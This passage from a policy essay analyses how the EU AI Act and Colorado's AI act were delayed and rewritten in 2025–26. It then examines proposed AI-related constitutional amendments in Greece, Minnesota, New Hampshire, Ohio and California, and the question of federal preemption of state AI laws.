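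Industry pressure is also well documented. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first but proposed a delay four months later. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) says that those consulted agreed on the need for simpler rules. It contains no impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were "technical in nature". It estimates savings of €297 million to €433 million, mostly from less administration, but gives no figure for the harm that a delay might do to job applicants or borrowers.

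These explanations are compatible. The missing standards were a real problem, and companies that wanted a delay anyway could point to them. Industry experts also sit on the committees that write the standards, so companies had some influence over how soon they would be ready. But missing standards cannot explain all the other changes:

- **AI literacy.** Since February 2025 companies had been obliged to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on governments to encourage such training. Legislators kept a duty on companies, but it now requires only "measures to support" AI literacy, with no guaranteed level for any individual.
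- **Registration.** A company can decide that its system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow task, even in an area such as hiring. The Commission proposed that companies no longer register such systems in a public database. Legislators kept the register but required less information.
- **Product safety.** AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.
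- **Machinery.** Most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must write equivalent protections into the machinery rules by August 2028.
- **Sensitive data.** More companies may use data such as people's ethnicity or health to detect bias in AI, if this is strictly necessary and other data would not work.

The change to the literacy duty is the most plausible example of learning from experience, because that duty was already in force. The regulation cites stakeholders' experience and data on the burden for small companies. But much of this evidence came from the businesses that had to comply, and evidence that training costs money doesn't show whether it prevented mistakes. The change on sensitive data is harder to classify as a loss or a gain, because it gives up some privacy to make discrimination easier to find.

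Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU postponed the rules without fixing them.

### A ban added in the same amendment

The regulation also added a protection that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or one that could foreseeably produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators acted after people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in large numbers of photos during the winter of 2025–26.

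This was a clear response to new knowledge, and it took less than a year. Nudification apps existed when the legislature passed the AI Act in 2024, but image generators had since become much better and more widely available. Legislators were able to make the change through the bill to delay the high-risk rules. Otherwise, they would have had to wait for the Commission to propose another amendment, since Parliament cannot propose legislation itself.

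### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's act applied to AI that was a substantial factor in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and healthcare. Developers, who make the systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to warn deployers about known risks, and deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system every year, and tell the attorney general if they found discrimination.

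Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. He feared that it would hold back the state's technology industry, and he objected that it targeted discriminatory results even when they were unintentional. Legislators failed to agree on a revision in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, they only postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

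A task force convened by the governor then spent six months on a new framework, according to Colorado House Democrats. Before the legislature could act on it, xAI, the company that makes Grok, challenged the 2024 act in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

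### The old duties and the new ones

The table compares the 2024 act with the signed text of its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management | A programme and yearly impact assessments | Removed. Companies keep records for three years |
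| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Removed |
| After an adverse decision | The main reasons for it and the data used | The software's role, within 30 days, and the types and sources of data on request |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | To the extent "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first |

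Suppose a large landlord uses software to score prospective tenants, and the software gives Black applicants lower scores than equally reliable white applicants. The 2024 act would have required the landlord to look for such patterns every year. Under the new act, a rejected applicant learns that software played a part, can correct a false eviction record, and can ask for a human to reconsider. But she sees only her own case. If she suspected a pattern, she could sue under existing discrimination law, but nobody has to collect the evidence beforehand.

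Some of the new rules are stronger. The 2024 act covered only AI, but its replacement covers most software that processes personal data and materially influences a decision, so a landlord couldn't avoid it by switching to a simple points formula. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the new act also removes conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies. Anyone who conducts a human review must have the training and authority to overrule the software, and must not simply accept its output. Developers and deployers can no longer use a contract to shift liability to each other for their own part in unlawful discrimination. But the new act no longer covers decisions about legal services, and it exempts healthcare providers from most duties except when they act as employers.

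### Why Colorado changed course

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so nobody could have learned from how it worked in practice. A lack of standards also explains little of the early revision, because the act let companies show reasonable care by following an existing risk-management framework from the US government's standards institute.

The evidence of pressure is stronger. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. The federal government also opposed state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites the EU's agreement to delay its own act as another source of pressure, but that agreement came in May 2026, after the task force had finished its work. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 could have influenced the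 task force.

Some evidence suggests that the revision was an honest correction. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive". Taft describes several years of negotiations that included people who wanted more regulation. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the sponsors said that people deserve to know the criteria behind a decision and to have mistakes corrected. The final text only partly delivers this, because it no longer expressly requires a company to give the main reasons for its decision. The attorney general's rules could restore some of that detail.

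The large majorities are weak evidence that legislators had changed their minds about the duty of care. A court had already blocked the old act, so some may have voted for the new one because the alternative was no enforceable protections. Legislators most likely compromised under pressure, keeping rights that consumers can use after a decision but dropping companies' duties to prevent bad decisions.

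### What a constitutional clause would have blocked

If Colorado's voters had put the whole 2024 act into the state constitution that November, amending it would have required two-thirds of each house, or 24 senators and 44 representatives. The 2026 bill had far more votes than that. But the change would also have needed 55% of the vote at a general election, and the first one was in November 2026. So the original duties would have started in February 2026, though the federal court could still have blocked them, because state constitutions must also comply with federal law.

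Entrenchment would probably not have saved the 2024 rules for long, but it might have forced the state to try them first. By November, voters could have seen some impact assessments and judged whether companies were leaving. Instead, legislators included a "safety clause" in the new act, a declaration that it is needed immediately for public peace, health or safety, which prevents opponents from forcing a referendum on it.

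However, few drafters would put yearly impact assessments in a constitution. A more plausible clause would guarantee everyone a human review of any automated decision that seriously affects them. It would bind private parties as well as the state, and legislatures could add protections but not reduce them. The table compares the effects of this clause with those of one containing all the detailed rules each legislature passed in 2024.

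| Change | Clause with the detailed rules | Clause guaranteeing human review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU delay to the high-risk rules | Blocked | Mostly allowed, since the GDPR already provides for review of many decisions |
| EU literacy duty weakened | Blocked | Allowed |
| EU ban on sexual images without consent | Allowed if the clause is a floor | Allowed |
| Colorado's duty of care and impact assessments removed | Blocked | Allowed |
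| Colorado's human review limited to what is commercially reasonable | Blocked | Open to challenge |

The detailed clause would have stopped the EU from making the less justified cuts, but also from delaying rules that companies could not yet follow reliably. The human review clause would have allowed the delay, but also most of the cuts. In Colorado, it might have helped someone whose employer refused a review because it cost too much, but it would not have helped the rejected tenants find out that the software was biased against all of them.

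A constitutional ban on discrimination by automated systems might have gone further, but only if judges read it as requiring companies to look for discrimination in advance. Colorado could have argued that its ordinary discrimination law was enough. Drafters could settle this by writing "the legislature shall require developers and deployers to test for discrimination" and leaving the frequency and method to statute. The 2026 act would then have been hard to defend, but the legislature could still have replaced yearly assessments with something cheaper.

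The EU's entrenched Charter did not prevent the delay, but the amending regulation refers to the Charter in several places. The Commission's AI Office must comply with it when using its new enforcement powers, and member states must respect its rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The regulation also argues at some length that banning the sexual images is a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It makes no similar argument for the delay, and says only that the simplifications do not reduce the level of protection the AI Act seeks to achieve.

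## Proposed AI amendments in Greece and the US states

While the EU and Colorado were rewriting their AI statutes, politicians and campaigners elsewhere were trying to add AI provisions to constitutions. Greece's parliament has referred an AI clause to the next parliament. In the United States, proposals in Minnesota, New Hampshire, Ohio and California cover subjects as different as free speech and data centers. None of these amendments has taken effect, so the only evidence about them is their wording and how they have fared politically.

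### The Greek clause and the provisions of 2001

In May 2026 the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, presented his party, New Democracy, with a list of 30 constitutional changes, the first of which was a sentence on AI. The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* translates it as saying that AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", so that its risks are reduced and its advantages used. Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government in parliament, described the changes as a long-term guardrail.

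The government is open to the technology. It has modernised border surveillance and tax collection, and its online platform handles services ranging from divorces to football tickets, so the clause would apply to a state that already automates a good deal of its work.

Greek Reporter's *Greece Sets Out 30 Major Constitutional Reform Proposals* notes that the party left open whether the sentence would go into Article 5, Article 5A or a new Article 5B. Parliament has since voted on it as Article 5B, which would put it close to two provisions from 2001:

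- **Article 5A** gives everyone a right to information and a right to participate in the "information society". The state must make it easier to obtain, produce and exchange information electronically.
- **Article 9A** protects people from the collection, processing and use of their personal data, especially by electronic means. An independent authority must ensure this protection.

The 2001 revision also gave constitutional rights horizontal effect where they suit relations between private parties.

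Articles 5A and 9A leave much of their content to statute, but Article 9A identifies who has the right, what it protects them from and who enforces it. The proposed AI clause names no enforcer. Under Article 9A, the enforcer is the data protection authority, which fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 and Greece's migration ministry €175,000 in 2024 over surveillance systems in camps for asylum seekers. It imposed both fines under the GDPR, so they rested mainly on ordinary legislation, but a government could not abolish the authority by a simple majority.

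### Two parliaments and 180 votes

Amending the Greek constitution takes two successive parliaments. The first decides which provisions need revision, and the second, formed after a general election, decides what they will say. The first parliament votes twice on each provision, at least a month apart. One of the two parliaments must approve by three-fifths of all members (180 of 300), and the other needs only 151 votes. There is no referendum, and five years must pass between revisions. The last revision ended in November 2019.

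In July 2026 the AI clause received 161 votes in favour and 94 against, with 39 members voting "present". In the final vote on 16 September, 161 members voted in favour, 95 against and 37 "present", according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). Every provision on the ballot went forward to the next parliament, but because none reached 180 votes, each will need 180 there.

In September, 37 members voted "present", declining to take a position for now. If they had supported the AI clause, it would have had 198 votes, and the next parliament could have adopted it with 151. But they had a reason to withhold support even if they liked the clause. Most Greek constitutional lawyers think that the first parliament decides which provisions may change but not their new content. In 2019, a parliament with a New Democracy majority used the lower threshold to change how the president is elected,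 in a way the previous parliament's left-wing majority had not wanted. Because the opposition kept the total below 180, it will probably have a say in the final text.

According to Skai.gr, at least 15 provisions received 36 to 40 "present" votes, and parties might still agree on these. The AI clause falls within that range. But an election is due by the summer of 2027, and nobody knows who will hold the seats afterwards.

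The votes are weak evidence of what members think of AI. The provisions on press freedom, universities and property also received 160 or 161 votes each, so most members seem to have voted on the package as a whole. The opposition statements that The Press Project, a left-leaning news site, collected in May were about the government's credibility and a farm subsidy scandal, and none mentioned AI.

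### A welfare claim refused by software

Suppose a later Greek government lets software decide claims for income support. Maria, a cleaner in Patras, applies. Her electricity meter also supplies her sister's flat, so her recorded use is high for her declared income. The program classifies her as hiding earnings and refuses her claim, and no official looks at the file.

If Maria relied on Article 5B, she would find that the clause places its duty on AI, and she cannot sue a program. A judge could reasonably read the clause as placing the duty on the ministry that runs the program, but would then have to decide whether it favours her or the ministry. Maria would argue that she has little freedom without an income, and the ministry would reply that catching fraud makes society more prosperous. The clause names both freedom and prosperity as aims but does not rank them. The Greek word *ευημερία*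 can mean either "prosperity" or, as The Press Project translates it, "wellbeing", which would suit Maria better. The clause also does not mention an explanation, a human review or any other remedy.

Maria's best argument would rest on the clause's wording about risk. An unchecked program does nothing to reduce the risk of wrongful refusals, so a court could hold that the state must provide some safeguard. Spain's Constitutional Court similarly read a minimum content into the constitution's computer clause by drawing on a data protection convention. Greek judges could draw on the GDPR, but the GDPR would already protect Maria without the clause.

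Maria would probably do better to start with existing law. The Greek constitution already entitles people to a hearing before officials act against their rights or interests. A 2022 statute generally bars public bodies from using AI in decisions affecting people's rights unless a specific law with suitable safeguards permits it. Article 5B would matter most if parliament repealed that statute. Maria could then argue that the state had stopped reducing AI's risks, though the ministry could answer that the same sentence of the article also requires the state to use AI's advantages.

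### Komaitis's case for enforceable duties

Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, argues in the newspaper To Vima that a vague reference to AI would be merely symbolic. In his view, software that helps decide who receives welfare, whom the tax office investigates or whom the police stop exercises state power, so a constitution should limit it as it limits officials. He also worries that much of this software belongs to private companies outside Greece, beyond the reach of the Greek parliament.

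He would put five enforceable duties in the constitution:

- People must be able to challenge automated decisions that affect them.
- Humans must remain legally and politically responsible for those decisions.
- Independent bodies must be able to audit the systems.
- The state must act in advance to prevent algorithmic bias.
- Automation must not override human judgement in life-altering decisions.

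These would help Maria a great deal. She could demand a review and explain the shared meter, and the ministry could not blame the program. An audit might also show that the electricity test wrongly rejects many people who share a home.

Some of these duties would stay useful longer than others. People will want to challenge decisions and find out who is responsible for them whatever technology the state uses. The rule about human judgement is riskier because it could force the state to keep using a worse method, as would a guarantee of a human doctor for every diagnosis. The duty to prevent bias depends on which kind of fairness a court has in mind, and a statute can define that more precisely. A stronger Article 5B could guarantee the right to challenge decisions and require a responsible official, and leave audits and bias testing to ordinary legislation. The next parliament could write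 such a clause if 180 members agree.

### Mareta's criticism of the revision

Dimitra Mareta (2026) objects to the whole revision in *Greece is revising its constitution*, arguing that it would turn the governing party's programme into constitutional law. Her main examples are the plan to end permanent tenure for civil servants and a balanced-budget requirement, which she regards as permanent austerity. She also points out that the proposals were supported only by New Democracy, one member of a small right-wing party, and some independents, several of them from the far right.

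This criticism applies much more strongly to the budget rule than to the AI clause. A balanced-budget requirement would stop a later left-wing government from borrowing to pay for its policies. The problem with the AI clause is instead that it is so general that a government of any party could accept it.

The amendment procedure partly addresses her concerns. New Democracy won 158 seats in 2023, so a similar result would leave it needing 22 votes from other members to reach 180. That protects the constitution from a single party, but the far right, which also concerns her, might supply the missing votes. Because parliament votes on each provision separately, members who reject the budget rule can still support the AI clause.

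### Four proposals in US states

The American proposals differ more from one another than from the Greek one.

| State | What the amendment would do | Where it stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minnesota (SF 4114) | Declare that AI has no right to free speech | Still in a Senate committee in mid-April 2026 |
| New Hampshire (CACR 6) | Create a right to compute | Killed in January 2026 |
| Ohio | Ban data centers above 25 megawatts | Short of signatures in June 2026, now aiming for the 2027 ballot |
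| California | Void laws in which AI replaced human decisions | Announced on 7 December 2026 |

### Free speech in Minnesota

A bipartisan group of Minnesota legislators introduced SF 4114 in March 2026. It would have asked voters that November whether to amend the state constitution to say that "artificial intelligence does not have the right to free speech". *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the bill as part of a package that also included a ban on chatbots for children.

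One sponsor, Senator Erin Maye Quade, was reacting to a lawsuit over the suicide of a Florida teenager who had been using a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. Maye Quade asked whether people wanted to live in a state whose constitution would shield a billionaire whose app encouraged a child to die.

Critics replied that the amendment could restrict people as well as software. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, said that AI is a tool, like a printing press or a camera, rather than an independent speaker, and that the people who use it keep their rights. Maye Quade answered that the First Amendment protects human beings and that AI programs are "platforms built by people".

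Both sides agree that AI is not a person, but they disagree about how the sentence would affect the people who make or use it. Suppose a tenant uses AI to write a leaflet in Somali criticising the city council, and the city fines her for distributing it. The city could argue that the state constitution does not protect the words because they came from AI. The sponsors surely did not intend this, but their text does not rule it out. A narrower clause could provide that a company may not use the state's free speech guarantee to avoid liability for harm caused by its chatbot. That would address Maye Quade's example without affecting the tenant's right to free speech.

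The amendment would also change less than either side suggests, because a state constitution cannot reduce rights under the federal one. Both the tenant and the company could still rely on the First Amendment. In the Florida case, a federal court rejected the company's free speech argument without any special clause on AI, and the family later settled.

Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected more generally that state constitutions are meant to add to people's liberties, as Montana's "right to know" does, and that Minnesota would be using its constitution to take one away. States have not always followed that ideal. Virginia's clause against same-sex marriage removed a liberty, as did many states' bans on alcohol.

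### The right to compute in New Hampshire

A right to compute protects people's freedom to own and use computers and software, including AI. Montana passed the first such law in 2025, as an ordinary statute. It requires government restrictions on the lawful use of computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A proposed amendment in New Hampshire, CACR 6, would have put a right to compute in the state constitution. A committee voted 17 to 0 against it, and the House rejected it in January 2026.

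The proposal shows that an amendment can entrench freedom from AI regulation as easily as protection from AI. If New Hampshire had adopted it with a test like Montana's, and the legislature later barred landlords from scoring tenants with software, a landlord could argue that the ban restricted his right to compute. The state would have to prove that it had a compelling reason and that no milder rule would work. The state might win, but every AI law would be open to the same kind of challenge, and legislators might drop some bills to avoid a lawsuit.

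Montana's legislature can avoid the problem by writing an exception into its next AI statute, whereas New Hampshire would have needed supermajorities of both legislators and voters to add an exception to a constitutional right. The right could also have hindered a later legislature from extending protection similar to that in the state's 2018 voter-adopted privacy clause to data held by companies.

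People who value the right have a reasonable argument for entrenching it. They expect frightened legislators to restrict useful technology too early, just as supporters of AI protections expect legislators to give in to lobbying. Both arguments depend on predicting which kind of mistake later legislatures will make.

### Ohio's limit on data centers

The Ohio initiative would ban the construction of data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A data center running constantly at that level would use roughly as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. Campaigners needed about 413,000 signatures to reach the November 2026 ballot and had about 76,600 by June. They are now aiming for 2027, and Ohio lets them keep the signatures they have collected.

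Proposing a statute would have required fewer signatures, but Ohio's legislature can amend, by simple majority, a statute that voters have passed. Voters legalised cannabis by statute in 2023, and legislators had narrowed the law by the end of 2025. Choosing a constitutional amendment is therefore understandable, even for a rule that contains a number.

The 25-megawatt limit is the weakest part of Ohio's proposed amendment. If chips become more efficient, a 25-megawatt site will do far more computing in 2035 than it does now. That would be a serious problem if the aim is to limit AI, though not if it is to limit the strain on the power grid. The limit might also be needlessly low if Ohio's grid grew or a company offered to build its own solar plant. The European Commission can adjust the computing threshold in the AI Act within months. To change its limit, Ohio would need another amendment,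 proposed by three-fifths of each house or by a new petition and then approved by a majority of voters.

The ban would also do nothing for an Ohioan whom an algorithm had treated unfairly, because, like earlier constitutional bans on particular technologies, it controls what people may build in one place. An Ohio insurer could run the same software in a data center in Indiana.

### Human lawmaking in California

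On 7 December 2026 Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, announced a constitutional amendment to preserve "the primacy of human decision making" in lawmaking. It would go into Article IV, which governs the legislature. A law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation. Focal News' *California Assemblymember Maggy Krell Proposes Constitutional Amendment* (2026) reports that she did not specify how anyone would determine whether this had happened.

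Legislators already use AI to draft bills. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona Republican, used ChatGPT to draft part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes, and Clyde Vanel, a New York Democrat, used an AI model to research and draft a bill on rental agreements. Companies also sell AI products for legislative work, some of which forecast whether a bill will pass. According to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, no regulations limit this use of AI or require a human to draft a law, and several experts worry about bias and mistakes.

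Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the public broadcaster NPR that a law against the use of AI has to spell out which uses it forbids, and to whom. The first news reports show why, as the amendment would stop people from using AI to draft legislation according to a photo caption in WCSU's *AI is not the 4th branch of government* (2026), a copy of the NPR story. Krell's own words are narrower, since a legislator who asks a chatbot for a draft, reads it, changes it and votes for it has still made the decision.

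Between those readings are many harder cases:

- A legislator's assistant has AI write a 200-page bill, and the members who vote for it read only a summary.
- A program ranks 5,000 public comments, and the committee reads the top 50.
- A lobbyist drafts a bill with AI and gives it to a legislator without mentioning this.

The penalty makes vague wording more harmful. If California passed a law on chatbots for children, a company that had broken it might discover that a legislative assistant used AI to write two definitions. The company could then ask a court to void the whole law. Judges would have to examine drafts and private messages to learn how legislators made their decisions, which courts normally avoid. An amendment meant to control AI could therefore help AI companies escape regulation. A duty to disclose the use of AI in drafting, with no effect on a law's validity, would prevent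 most of these problems.

Still, Krell has a better reason than most to use a constitution. A legislature normally cannot bind the next one by statute on how to make laws, so a lasting rule on the subject has to be constitutional. The amendment also concerns how a community makes its decisions, and Holmes's defence of entrenchment is strongest for rules of that kind. If the legislature agrees to propose the amendment, voters will probably not vote on it before 2028.

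### Why a state constitution gives no shelter from Congress

Congress can preempt a state constitution as easily as a state statute, because the Supremacy Clause applies despite anything "in the Constitution or Laws of any State". Congress can choose whether to use this power, as the law professor Elizabeth Joh explains in 99% Invisible's *Constitution Breakdown #9*. A federal statute that guaranteed companies the right to build data centers would override Ohio's ban, however many voters approved it.

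Congress can preempt state rules about what companies and individuals do, but the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot tell state legislatures what laws to pass or not to pass. Krell's amendment is about a state legislature's own work, so Congress would struggle to override it.

Proposals to preempt state AI laws have changed considerably in 18 months. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) described a ten-year moratorium on these laws as looming over the states, but the Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Wolffe reported that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws.

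In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft AI bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lawyers disagreed about how much state law it would displace. DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, expected many state laws to survive, because the bill exempts generally applicable laws and does not cover what happens after a company deploys a model, but thought three state laws on developers of the most advanced models were at risk. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the preemption "sweeping" and thought it made the bill harmful overall, although he considered the bill's safety framework the best anyone had yet proposed in Congress.

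AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, made a related request in response to Trahan's later FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, it asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, there could be a period with no rules.

By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By contrast, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three main proposals before Congress in early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would preempt stronger state laws.

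Preemption like that in the June draft would probably not have affected the four state amendments, since none of them regulates how developers build or test models. It would most threaten state clauses of a kind not yet put to voters, such as a constitutional duty on developers to test their models for discrimination before release.
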